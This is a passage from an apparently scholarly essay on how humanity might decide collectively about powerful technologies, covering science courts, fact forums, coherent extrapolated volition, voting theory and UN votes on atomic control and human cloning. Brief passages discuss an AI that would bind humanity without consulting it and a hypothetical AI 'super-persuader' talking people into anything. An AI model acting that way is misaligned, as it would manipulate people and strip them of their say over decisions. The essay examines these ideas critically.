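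De Jouvenel relied on competition among institutes as a safeguard against any one group of experts. But funders can influence which futures institutes study, and Futuribles itself depended on the Ford Foundation. His own record suggests why rival forecasts are useful. According to the futures magazine Farsight, Hitler deceived him in an interview, and German troops marched into the Rhineland a week after it was published.

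In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" to deal with disputes about present facts. It soon became known as the science court. In 1976 he led a presidential advisory group's task force that worked out the details. The organisers would first pick out the factual questions in a policy dispute. Scientists from the opposing sides would then present their evidence and cross-examine each other before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would publish a report on what the evidence established and what remained uncertain. They would not recommend a policy, and officials would be free to ignore their findings.

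Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* gave the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. A science court could judge whether the system was technically feasible and leave its politics and morality to others. Pamuk, a political theorist, objected in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that people cannot debate the science apart from the policy it is meant to serve. Garfield's own example supports her. It might be feasible to stop half the missiles but not 99 per cent of them, so the judges would have to know how many the system must stop to count as a success, which depends on how many deaths people would accept.

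The same difficulty came up in practice in 1977, when the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line that was to cross farmland. The protesting farmers wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line as well as about its effects on health, and the court never sat.

Pamuk also found Kantrowitz's court elitist. Kantrowitz thought it would reduce the power of elites, because scientists already advised governments in private and a public cross-examination would at least expose them to challenge. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (1993), he was still describing his efforts to get a major public test of the court. Pamuk proposed a redesigned court in which experts would argue for and against a particular policy before a jury of ordinary citizens, who would weigh the facts and values together.

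Drexler adapted Kantrowitz's idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and called his version a fact forum. He thought societies would handle nanotechnology badly if they could not agree on what it could do. In his procedure, each side would first list the facts it considered most important, in order. A referee would then lead the two sides through rounds of argument, cross-examination and negotiation, starting with the top items on the lists, to find statements both could accept. A technical panel would write opinions on what was known and what was uncertain about the points still in dispute. The forum would publish the arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions, but give no policy advice.

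Drexler's main improvement on Kantrowitz's proposal is negotiation. Kantrowitz's judges would rule on a dispute, while Drexler's referee would first have the two sides negotiate to narrow it. Neither side could easily deny a statement of fact later if both had signed it. Drexler wanted technically competent panellists rather than a cross-section of the public. He argued that courts need ordinary people on juries because courts can take away someone's liberty or property, which a fact forum could not do.

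Drexler later took part in the kind of dispute he had designed the forum for. Between 2001 and 2003 he and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in print over whether machines could ever build things molecule by molecule as Drexler described. They had no referee or panel. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children, and neither man changed his mind. A referee could at least have made them specify which reactions each thought impossible. But much of the quarrel concerned machines that nobody had built, so a panel might have had to report that it did not know, as will often happen when people must decide early.

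### A treaty to review new technologies

The ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Canada, wanted governments to create a body that could act on what it learned, whereas fact forums would have advised whoever was in charge. In 2003, the group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials because it worried that companies were selling products with tiny engineered particles before anyone had tested them properly. During the same campaign, it proposed an International Convention on the Evaluation of New Technologies, which would set up a United Nations body to track, assess, and accept or reject new technologies.

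Governments would decide, though the ETC Group also wanted social movements and affected communities to take part in the assessments. The body would consider jobs, livelihoods and who would own the technology, as well as health and the environment. It would cover any important new technology, so diplomats would not have to start over each time one appeared. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, by contrast, covered only atomic energy.

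A reviewing body would have trouble choosing when to act, a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is expensive. The ETC Group relied on the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. A permanent body could also revisit its judgements, so an early mistake would do less damage, provided that a rejected technology could be reviewed again.

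Later research on nanomaterials gave the campaigners some support. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos fibres. Short or tangled nanotubes did not. The finding justified caution about long nanotubes, but it suggests that a single verdict on all nanotechnology would have been much too broad.

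Governments have not negotiated the convention. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, after lobbying by the ETC Group and others, they recognised the importance of strengthening international, regional and national capacity to assess technologies, but this commits them to very little. The convention would also have the usual weakness of treaties, since countries that lead in a technology could stay out to keep others from rejecting their products.

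### Deciding without a ballot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different reason for avoiding an ordinary vote, which was that people often want things because they are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he imagined Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

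Yudkowsky proposed that the builders of a superhumanly intelligent AI should have it treat humanity in a similar way. The AI would work out what everyone alive would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and look for wishes that agreed. It would act where agreement was strong and hold back where wishes conflicted or the prediction was uncertain. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for disagreement to stop the AI than for agreement to make it act. The process could address almost any question, using whatever information the AI could discover, and no government would be able to resist the result.

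One difficulty is that better-informed people might not agree. Two people who learn the same facts in a different order may reach different conclusions, in which case the prediction depends on the order the programmers chose. If the AI acts only on broad agreement, it avoids imposing one faction's wishes on the rest, but it may not help with the disputes that most need settling. Whether humanity should transform itself, as Feinberg hoped, could easily be one of them.

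People would also have to accept a prediction of their judgement in place of the judgement itself. A voter who loses an election knows how she voted, but she could not check what a wiser version of herself would have wanted. Yudkowsky considered letting one person see the outcome and veto it, but not change it. He also pointed out that people might, on reflection, prefer to run their own affairs, and the AI would then have to let them, though this answers the concern only if the AI predicts that preference correctly.

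Yudkowsky soon described the 2004 paper as out of date, and he later became much more doubtful that anyone could carry out its plan safely. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that capturing humanity's real values was far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI. He still held the ideal but no longer thought the first AGI should try to meet it.

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, would leave the thinking to people and give them much longer to do it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divided humanity's task into three stages. People would first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and will stay low. They would then work out what kind of future is best, a stage he called the long reflection, and only afterward try to bring it about. Ord wanted people to make the technologies safe before choosing their goals, whereas Feinberg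 wanted them to choose before the technologies arrived.

The reflection Ord proposed might last for centuries, while ordinary life went on. Philosophers would take part, but the conversation would be open to everyone and draw on many cultures. During this time, people would have to avoid steps that closed off large parts of the future, such as remaking human nature everywhere at once. Ord did not propose a ballot or an assembly, and he did not set a date for an answer.

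The economist Robin Hanson called the idea a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 blog post. He argued that holding back irreversible change for so long would require something like a world government, which might never give up its power, and that people learn what they value more by trying things and competing than by discussion. Ord could answer that only irreversible steps have to wait, which leaves plenty of room for experiment. But someone would still have to decide which steps are irreversible and stop anyone from taking them, and Hanson's worry about power applies to that authority too.

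MacAskill conceded part of this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thought a true long reflection was unlikely and suggested aiming for a "morally exploratory world", in which different societies try different ways of living and better ideas tend to win over time. He also described a lock-in paradox, in which people may have to make some rules permanent, such as free speech and free movement, to prevent anyone from making everything else permanent. His version would not require humanity to reach a single decision at any particular time.

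### What the designs share and where they divide

| Design | Who decides | On what question | With what information | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller's electric voting | Every adult American; later, perhaps everyone | Any public question | News, and later shared world data | Direct democracy, details unstated |
| MINERVA | Participants and their delegates | Any public question | Group discussion and expert panels | Depends on the government |
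| Surmising forum | Existing governments and voters | Which futures to seek or avoid | Competing expert forecasts | None of its own |
| Science court and fact forum | Existing officials and voters | Policies that turn on disputed facts | Published findings after argument between experts | None of its own |
| ETC Group convention | Member states | Whether to accept a new technology | Continuing public assessments | Binding on states that join |
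| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that predicts people's wishes | Humanity's future | Whatever the AI can discover | Complete, if the AI works |
| Long reflection | Humanity, over generations | What future is best | Open discussion, perhaps for centuries | Restraint on irreversible steps |

Apart from Fuller, all these authors distrusted people's immediate opinions and wanted to improve them before anybody acted. Etzioni relied on conversation between citizens, Kantrowitz and Drexler on argument between experts, Yudkowsky on an AI's prediction of people's wishes, and Ord on time. Citizens can watch a discussion or a cross-examination and complain if it seems unfair, but they would have almost no way to tell whether an AI had predicted their wishes correctly.

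The proposals also differ on whether facts and values can be separated. Kantrowitz and Drexler thought a body with no say over policy could settle the facts for everyone. The Minnesota farmers refused a hearing on those terms, and Pamuk's jury would hear arguments about facts and values together. For a worldwide decision, combining the two approaches seems more promising than using either alone. Experts could publish what they agree on, as in a fact forum, and citizens could then ask the experts the questions they had left out.

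None of the designs would make a direct vote by the world's people binding. The ETC Group came closest to a binding decision through existing institutions, but it left that decision to governments. Yudkowsky's AI would bind everyone without asking them. Fuller and Etzioni wanted people to vote, but they let governments decide whether a worldwide result would count.

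## What theory says about a worldwide vote on technology

Even if governments agreed in advance to honour the result of a worldwide vote on a powerful technology, the organisers would still have to decide who could vote, how to add up the votes, what to put on the ballot and when to hold the vote. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have studied all these problems, mostly without technology in mind. Some of their results cast doubt on whether a vote would show what humanity wants.

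### Who should have a vote

Most electorates consist of adults who live in one territory. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2024) explained this by the fact that neighbours deal with one another often and on many matters, so they benefit from making rules together. On his account, distance never mattered in itself. Just before American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was almost closed to the world, and its government's decisions had little effect on foreigners, who therefore had little claim to a say in them. By the same reasoning, people in many countries would have a strong claim to a say in a company's decision to release an AI system worldwide, because it affects them.

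Goodin had earlier defended the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007), he pointed out that the principle becomes circular if it covers only the people whom a decision actually affects. For example, a country might vote on whether to allow software that translates as well as a professional. Translators abroad may lose their work if the voters allow it, while people abroad who can't afford a translator will lose out if they forbid it. Who is affected therefore depends on the result, which itself depends on who can vote. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

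That conclusion is much less strange for a transformative technology, which may well affect nearly everyone, than for a town's parking rules. Many people would take it as a reason to drop the principle, at least for local matters like parking.

A narrower rule would give a vote only to those who must obey the resulting law. Even this rule would give foreigners a vote on some laws, because, as Goodin notes, states claim a right to prosecute foreigners in other countries for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. But it would give no vote to a woman who loses her job to a foreign company's software, since no foreign law has ordered her to do anything. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) discusses the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's view that people form a political community when they care about each other's fate and want to share it. Humanity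 probably doesn't meet that condition. Still, altered genes would spread among strangers whether or not they cared about each other, and that seems a good reason to let them decide together.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby ask whether people with more at stake should have votes that count more. Weighted votes are attractive when the stakes are obvious, as when a dam will flood one village. With AI, people disagree about who will gain or lose and by how much, so officials would have to settle much of that dispute before assigning votes. Equal votes are cruder, but they don't require officials to predict who will gain or lose.

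The people with most at stake in Feinberg's long-range goals have not been born. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that leaving them out does not breach the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem gives this claim some support, even though the claim sounds plainly false. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it has changed which people exist. Someone born in 2200 could not complain that the policy had left her worse off, since without it she would never have lived.

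At most, this shows that no particular person could make the complaint. If one policy leads to a miserable population and another to a different, flourishing one, people voting today have a strong reason to prefer the second, whoever its members are. Voters can keep future people in mind or appoint someone to speak for them, but nobody can check whether that person represents them accurately. Children under 18, who are nearly 30 per cent of the people now alive, would normally have no vote either, though they would live with the result longest.

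### Whether the world is too large for democracy

Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, doubted that any arrangement on this scale could be democratic. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (Dahl, 1999), he argued that they cannot. He accepted that international bodies may do useful work, but thought that as a government grows, each citizen has less chance to take part in its decisions. Under a world government, he wrote, this chance "would diminish to the vanishing point".

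In *Is global democracy possible?*, Koenig-Archibugi (2011) used one of Dahl's earlier arguments against him. Dahl and Edward Tufte had written in 1973 that citizens might reasonably give up some personal influence for a government able to do what they want. For example, a country of five million people could ban an AI system by referendum and still feel most of its effects from abroad. Its citizens might then do better with a tiny share in a decision that covered everyone.

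Koenig-Archibugi then looked for conditions that every democracy has needed and the world lacks. Homogeneity did not seem to be one, since Steven Fish and Robin Brooks had studied 166 countries and found that ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy. Small size did not seem to be one either, since Andrew Rose had studied more than 200 countries and found that larger ones scored slightly better on most measures. World income inequality was 64 in 1998 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100, but Brazil and South Africa were democracies with scores of about 59. India had become a stable democracy even though it was poor and enormous and had 114 languages by the census's count.

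He could not dismiss one condition, the need for a central authority strong enough to protect people's right to vote and get decisions carried out. The world has no such authority. He found no proof that one could never arise, and concluded that global democracy was unlikely but not impossible.

This is a fair answer to the claim that the world is too poor or too varied. It's a weaker answer to the claim that the world is too big, because even India has less than a fifth of the world's people. All the evidence also comes from countries that already had a government. Indians share courts, an army and an election commission, but if a worldwide vote went wrong, the losing side would have nobody to appeal to.

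One of Dahl's worries was that citizens cannot keep watch on distant representatives. A single direct vote would avoid this problem because it would have no representatives. But the officials who worded the question and counted the answers would hold most of the power, and voters would have no regular way to remove them.

Some sceptics say the world has no *demos* (Greek for a people that governs itself). Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* distinguishes four meanings of this claim and finds none decisive. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest treating it as a practical question, and count a population as a demos if it could organise itself democratically and act as a unit, somewhat as a state does. Its members' opinions would have to combine into a consistent answer, and the members would have to understand the dispute in similar enough terms to accept that answer. A population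 might meet these conditions on some subjects but not others.

### How to add up the votes

If governments cast the votes, somebody must decide how much each vote counts. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued that citizens of different countries would have equal influence in a world assembly if each country's votes were proportional to the square root of its population. A country with a hundred times as many people as another would then have ten times as many votes.

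Penrose imagined that each country's citizens vote yes or no and its delegate then casts all the country's votes for the winning side. One citizen changes the country's position only if the other citizens split evenly. If the others vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an even split is a half with three voters in the country, about 8 per cent with 101 and about 0.8 per cent with 10,001. For a large number of voters N, the chance is close to √(2/(πN)), so multiplying the electorate by a hundred divides the chance by about ten.

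The square root comes from the way random votes spread out. If N people vote by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides is typically around √N, so the chance of a tie, and therefore of one citizen deciding the country's vote, shrinks roughly as 1/√N. A citizen's influence in the assembly is that chance multiplied by the country's influence there, which Penrose took to be proportional to its weight. The weight therefore has to grow as √N to give citizens of every country equal influence.

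A voter's chance of being decisive is about 1 in 4,700 in a country of 14 million voters and about 1 in 47,000 in one of 1.4 billion. The table applies the three rules to these countries and to the actual members of the United Nations, using the UN's population estimates for 2024.

| Rule | Weights, 1.4 billion people against 14 million | One citizen's influence, larger country against smaller | India and China's share of all votes | Share of the 129 least populous members |
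|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1:1 | 1:10 | 1% | 67% |
| Votes in proportion to population | 100:1 | 10:1 | 35% | 9% |
| Penrose's square root | 10:1 | 1:1 | 9% | 31% |

Weighting governments' votes by population favours citizens of large countries, even though it resembles one person, one vote, because each government casts its votes as a block. A narrow majority in India would decide how all of India's votes were cast. In a direct vote with ballots pooled across borders, each person has the same influence, so Penrose's correction is unnecessary.

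A two-thirds majority of states need not reflect the wishes of most people. If all 193 members of the United Nations vote, two-thirds is 129. The 129 least populous members have about 710 million people, less than 9 per cent of humanity, and could pass a measure against the votes of all the others. The 65 least populous, with under 1 per cent of humanity, could block one. In practice, small states don't line up against large ones like this.

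The square root rule depends heavily on the assumption that people vote independently, as if tossing coins. Real voters follow parties, religions and newspapers, so their votes are correlated. In 2004 the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues compared the rule with actual election results and found that large electorates do not produce results as close as it predicts. If the percentage gap between the sides is about as wide in large countries as in small ones, a citizen's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to population, and weighting votes by population rather than by its square root would equalise influence. Poland proposed square root votes for the European Union's Council in 2007, but the other governments rejected the proposal.

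### What a ballot can settle

Counting votes becomes harder still when there are more than two options. For example, humanity might fall into three equal groups that each rank three aims for technology: enlarging human capacities, as Feinberg hoped; material plenty; and restraint, which is close to what Branscomb wanted.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Capacities | Plenty | Restraint |
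| Group B | Plenty | Restraint | Capacities |
| Group C | Restraint | Capacities | Plenty |

Groups A and C prefer capacities to plenty, A and B prefer plenty to restraint, and B and C prefer restraint to capacities. Each aim therefore loses to another by two to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Suppose the organisers hold a vote between two aims and then put the winner against the third. If the first vote is between capacities and plenty, capacities wins and then loses to restraint. If it is between plenty and restraint, plenty wins and then loses to capacities. If it is between restraint and capacities, restraint wins and then loses to plenty. The aim left out of the first vote always wins, so an organiser who knew the rankings could choose the winner by setting the order of the votes, even if every ballot were counted correctly. An organiser who didn't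 know the rankings would still determine the winner this way, but by accident.

Changing the voting method does not remove the difficulty. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The method must accept any rankings people might have and always produce a consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. No single voter may dictate the outcome. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

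A popular alternative fails with the same three groups. Each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. All three aims get the same score, so capacities ties with plenty. If restraint is taken off the ballot, capacities beats plenty by two to one, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two aims. Whoever decides which aims to list can therefore change the order of the rest.

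Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method based on rankings is safe for every possible set of opinions, but it does not show that every vote will go wrong. With only two options, majority rule works well. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats voters equally, treats both options equally and responds sensibly to changes of opinion. But somebody must first reduce the question to two options. The ballot Goertzel remembered could not produce a cycle, because it offered only two aims.

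Cycles may also be rare. If every ranking were equally common, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and more often with more options. List and Koenig-Archibugi point out that real opinions are not spread so evenly, and that slight unevenness can make cycles much less likely. Researchers have found few cycles in actual votes, though List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study of opinions across countries.

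The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the options can be placed along a line so that every voter likes an option less the further it lies, in either direction, from their favourite. The favourite option of the voter in the middle then wins. The three aims can be placed on a line from less change to more, with restraint at one end, plenty in the middle and capacities at the other end. Groups A and B fit this line, but group C does not, because it likes both ends better than the middle. If group C came to see the question as one of how much to change, it would still want restraint most but would rank plenty above capacities. Plenty would then beat each of the other aims by two to one.

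Discussion can therefore help people reach a decision even if it changes nobody's first choice. List and Koenig-Archibugi cite experiments in which groups of citizens discussed local or national questions and their rankings moved closer to a common line. Still, group C might have good reasons for its ranking. Its members may think that plenty would use up the planet, while better minds might save it. Pressing them to put the aims in the usual order would simplify the vote but ignore those reasons.

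List and Koenig-Archibugi took their international example from the negotiations over the International Criminal Court. Some governments wanted a strong, independent court, others a weak one or none, and others a court under the Security Council. List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred each camp's ranking of these options from its arguments, and the rankings formed a cycle like the one above. Over the following years of meetings, supporters of a strong court relied mostly on persuasion, and hundreds of campaigning groups gave small delegations legal advice and translations. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against, and 21 abstained.

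The case is encouraging but limited. List and Koenig-Archibugi had to guess at the governments' second and third choices, and they used governments as stand-ins for the world's people. The chair's skill in assembling a package of concessions also helped produce the agreement. The United States and China both voted against it and have never joined, so the process persuaded most governments but not two of those that would matter most in any decision about AI.

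A consistent majority may not be enough either. If group B grew until it held more than half the world's people, the cycle would disappear and plenty would win every vote. The other two groups would disagree with group B as much as before and have no new reason to cooperate.

### Deciding early or late

Collingridge's dilemma also makes it hard to choose when to hold the vote. Nobody would know the technology's harms early on, and by the time they were known, people would already depend on it.

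Leaded petrol shows how much harm a late decision can do. An American engineer found in 1921 that adding lead to petrol stopped engines knocking. Some doctors warned of poisoning within a few years, but they could not prove harm at the low levels most people would breathe. Manufacturers then built engines, and oil companies built refineries, to suit the new fuel. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was strong, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

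Collingridge assumed that later generations would recognise a technology's harm but struggle to afford the remedy, as people did with lead. Feinberg's case for deciding early adds that people altered by a technology could not judge their own alteration. If he was right, waiting would not reveal the harm.

Although waiting is dangerous, early voters would still know too little to choose anything but vague goals. A 1968 vote for much longer lives, for example, would not have settled whether to accept a treatment that doubled lifespan and halved fertility, a choice voters could hardly have foreseen.

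In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge drew a different lesson from the dilemma. Because people will make mistakes when they lack knowledge, he wanted them to prefer options that are easy to correct, watch for errors and avoid becoming dependent on any one technology. Molecular biologists had done something similar. They paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, agreed on strict precautions at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, and relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

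An early worldwide vote could follow this pattern by permitting limited trials and requiring another vote before anyone went further. Feinberg's concern would still apply to steps that change the voters or that nobody can undo, and there is a strong case for deciding on those beforehand. But if opinions form a cycle, each new vote could overturn the last one, and every change of direction would burden people.

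### Ideals or evident evils

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that reformers should find and fight the worst evils rather than try to build an ideal society. By this reasoning, a worldwide vote should ask which evils to fight. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg quoted Popper's argument at length in a 1970 column for The Washington Post. Popper thought large numbers of people could agree to fight suffering, injustice and war, because those who suffer can judge for themselves and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. He thought few people, if any, could judge a plan for a whole society.

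This is a strong objection to asking the world to choose among ideals. People who disagree about enlarging human capacities may well agree that nobody should release an engineered plague. Voting against particular harms would also require less agreement, since voters wouldn't need to share a religion or a theory of the good life.

Popper's method works less well for harms that have not happened yet. No one can testify to having suffered them, so people must rely on forecasts of the kind Popper distrusted. People also disagree about which things are evils and which are part of a good life. Feinberg thought human finitude a cause of despair, while Branscomb wanted to protect the species as it is. Even where people agree on a list of evils, they must decide which to tackle first, and the combined rankings of three groups can form a cycle over three evils as easily as over three ideals.

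Lederberg called Popper's argument "faultless" as a way to unite a liberal society, but he made an exception for human survival. He feared that the survival of the human community might already be a utopian ideal. Achieving it would take long-range planning for the whole world, and people had little experience of such planning, few institutions suited to it, and not even the will to begin.

This exception did not lead Lederberg to support a worldwide decision like Feinberg's. He thought humanity was too divided to work out such plans, and that piecemeal planning would have to do until it had rebuilt its institutions. He also denied that anyone was wise enough to judge technologies on a grand scale, and asked who would have known enough to fund Gutenberg. In 1970 nobody could yet say whether the Manhattan Project, which built the atom bomb, would lead to the end of world history or to a new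 beginning.

His doubt applies to voters as well as officials. In 1450, a majority of the world's people would have known no more about the effects of printing than the people who lent Gutenberg money. Lederberg thought the institutions built with research money matter more than particular discoveries, and he valued universities because they train sceptical teachers and critics. On this view, people should prepare for a worldwide decision by building institutions that can notice mistakes, and should not expect much from the decision until those institutions exist.

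### What would make decisions about AI legitimate

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what governments would need if AI systems came to surpass people by a wide margin. They wanted decision-makers with unusual wisdom and technical understanding, who could impose worldwide arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties. A worldwide vote would do badly on speed. As an alternative, they allowed for slowing the technology down until slower methods of deciding can keep up. A vote on advanced AI would need such a slowdown, because otherwise developers may finish building the technology before the vote is held.

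Bostrom and colleagues also explained how advanced AI could weaken the usual reasons for voting. Political participation brings in information, protects people's interests and may be valuable in itself. If an AI system had all the information voters had and could predict what they wanted, the only remaining reason to vote would be the value of taking part. They also imagined a "super-persuader" able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. People's consent would then prove little, unless perhaps each person had a capable AI adviser. If referendum campaigns used such systems, a large majority could reflect only who owned the best one.

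They also saw a problem with giving digital minds the vote, because someone could copy a digital voter a million times and all the copies might vote alike. A society could deny the vote to minds equivalent to human ones, restrict the making of new minds, or accept that political power would go to whoever could pay for the most copies. One form of the first option would make each voter share a single vote with any copies, so that copying brought no advantage. The all-affected principle offers little help, since every copy would have its own interests.

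In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal objected to judging AI governance mainly by its results. They argued that legitimacy also depends on how people reach decisions, and requires at least a minimum of democracy. They concluded that much existing global governance of AI falls short of this, and that handing certain kinds of decision to AI systems would make the problem worse. On their account, an AI that correctly predicted everyone's wishes, as Yudkowsky once proposed, would still leave people without a say.

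The results of a vote matter, since even a perfectly fair one could lead to a catastrophe. But people who expect to disagree about which results are good also have a reason to care about the procedure, because it is the part they can judge beforehand.

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed grading AI companies and public bodies by how much of a decision they hand over to a democratic process. An organisation gets a low grade if it consults the public but keeps the final choice, and a higher one if it is bound by the public's decision. By this standard, a worldwide vote that governments and companies could ignore would rank near the bottom, even if every adult on Earth took part.

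## What happened when governments voted on technologies at the United Nations

Governments have voted on powerful technologies at the United Nations since 1946. They have been free to ignore most of the results, so the record is a fair test of whether such votes change what states do. Most of the votes concerned weapons, and the states most advanced in the technology usually voted no, abstained or stayed away.

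### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The General Assembly used its first resolution, in January 1946, to set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for giving them up.

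The plan would have created an international authority to run the plants that produce nuclear fuel, and to license and inspect other atomic work. According to an American government summary in the nuclear archive of the human rights group ICAAD, only the authority could have done research on atomic explosives. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

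All this was to happen in stages, and their order determined who took the risk. The United States would destroy its bombs only once controls were working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors from a position of weakness, since only its rival was armed. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a different order. A treaty would immediately ban making and using atomic weapons, and states would destroy their stocks within three months of ratification. The veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could reliably check whether other countries were secretly building bombs.

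The two sides moved closer that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet papers in which a scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, and the main remaining dispute was over punishment.

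Baruch then insisted on a yes-or-no ballot. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946), the commission approved his plan in principle on 20 December by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining. Gromyko had already withdrawn from the discussion. Ten days later the commission adopted a full report, again by 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the result a triumph for the American plan. Poland's delegate praised the work but abstained because the five great powers did not agree.

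The victory had no practical effect. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council asked for a second report. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution approving the commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November over the Soviet bloc's opposition, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

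The Soviet Union's objection to losing the veto was reasonable from its point of view. It had just lost a vote 10–0 and had some grounds for expecting to lose again. A New Zealand parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the control agency would become "an international trust dominated by the United States", which could always count on a majority. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* also gives the Soviet argument that Baruch's proposal did not itself prohibit the bomb.

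But a better voting rule would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. Gromyko's memory may have been unreliable after so long, but his account fits the dates. If he was right, neither leader meant to make the bargain their negotiators were discussing. The vote made Soviet isolation public, which was useful to Washington, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

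### Science in general, 1968 and 1975

In 1968, the year of Feinberg's book, the Assembly took up a much broader question: whether scientific advances might endanger people's rights. A UN human rights conference in Tehran had warned of this danger that spring. The Assembly responded on 19 December with resolution 2450, which asked the Secretary-General to study the problem.

The study was to cover the effect of recording devices on privacy, the protection of people's bodies and minds as biology and medicine advanced, and the limits a democratic society should place on electronics. It was also to consider how to balance scientific progress with humanity's "intellectual, spiritual, cultural and moral advancement". This last question is close to Feinberg's, but the Assembly referred it to UN officials and experts, while he wanted hundreds of millions of people to discuss it.

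In November 1975 the Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Use of Scientific and Technological Progress in the Interests of Peace and for the Benefit of Mankind, which the Soviet Union and its allies had promoted. No state voted against it, though a group of mostly Western states abstained. The declaration asks governments to protect privacy and the integrity of the human personality, and not to use science for aggression. It also asks them to stop the use of science to restrict human rights, "particularly by the State organs", though the Soviet authorities were confining dissidents in psychiatric hospitals in the same decade.

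Governments could support the declaration without committing to much because it did not name a technology, define a forbidden act or provide for anyone to check on them. Branscomb had likewise complained that agreeing on Feinberg's goals was the easy part.

Still, the subject stayed on the UN's agenda and eventually led to more specific texts. In 1990 the Assembly adopted guidelines on computer files of personal data, and in 1991 it adopted principles to protect people with mental illness, including from wrongful confinement. Neither text was binding, and both came more than twenty years after the 1968 resolution. European states had already opened a binding treaty on personal data for signature in 1981.

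### Human cloning, 2001–2005

After British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, almost no government wanted anyone to clone a human baby. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it.

The same technique can also produce an embryo that scientists use as a source of stem cells and never implant. Supporters of this research hoped it would lead to treatments for disease. The United States, Costa Rica and others, strongly encouraged by the Vatican, wanted the treaty to ban both uses. They thought it wrong to create human embryos in order to destroy them, and feared that a treaty that banned only cloning babies would imply approval of the research. Belgium, Britain and others replied that countries could ban the research at home, and that the states doing it would never join a treaty that outlawed it.

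In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, and the Assembly then shortened the delay to one. By late 2004 neither camp could expect a treaty that the important states would join, and Italy suggested a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 of the 191 members did not vote, so fewer than half of all members voted for it.

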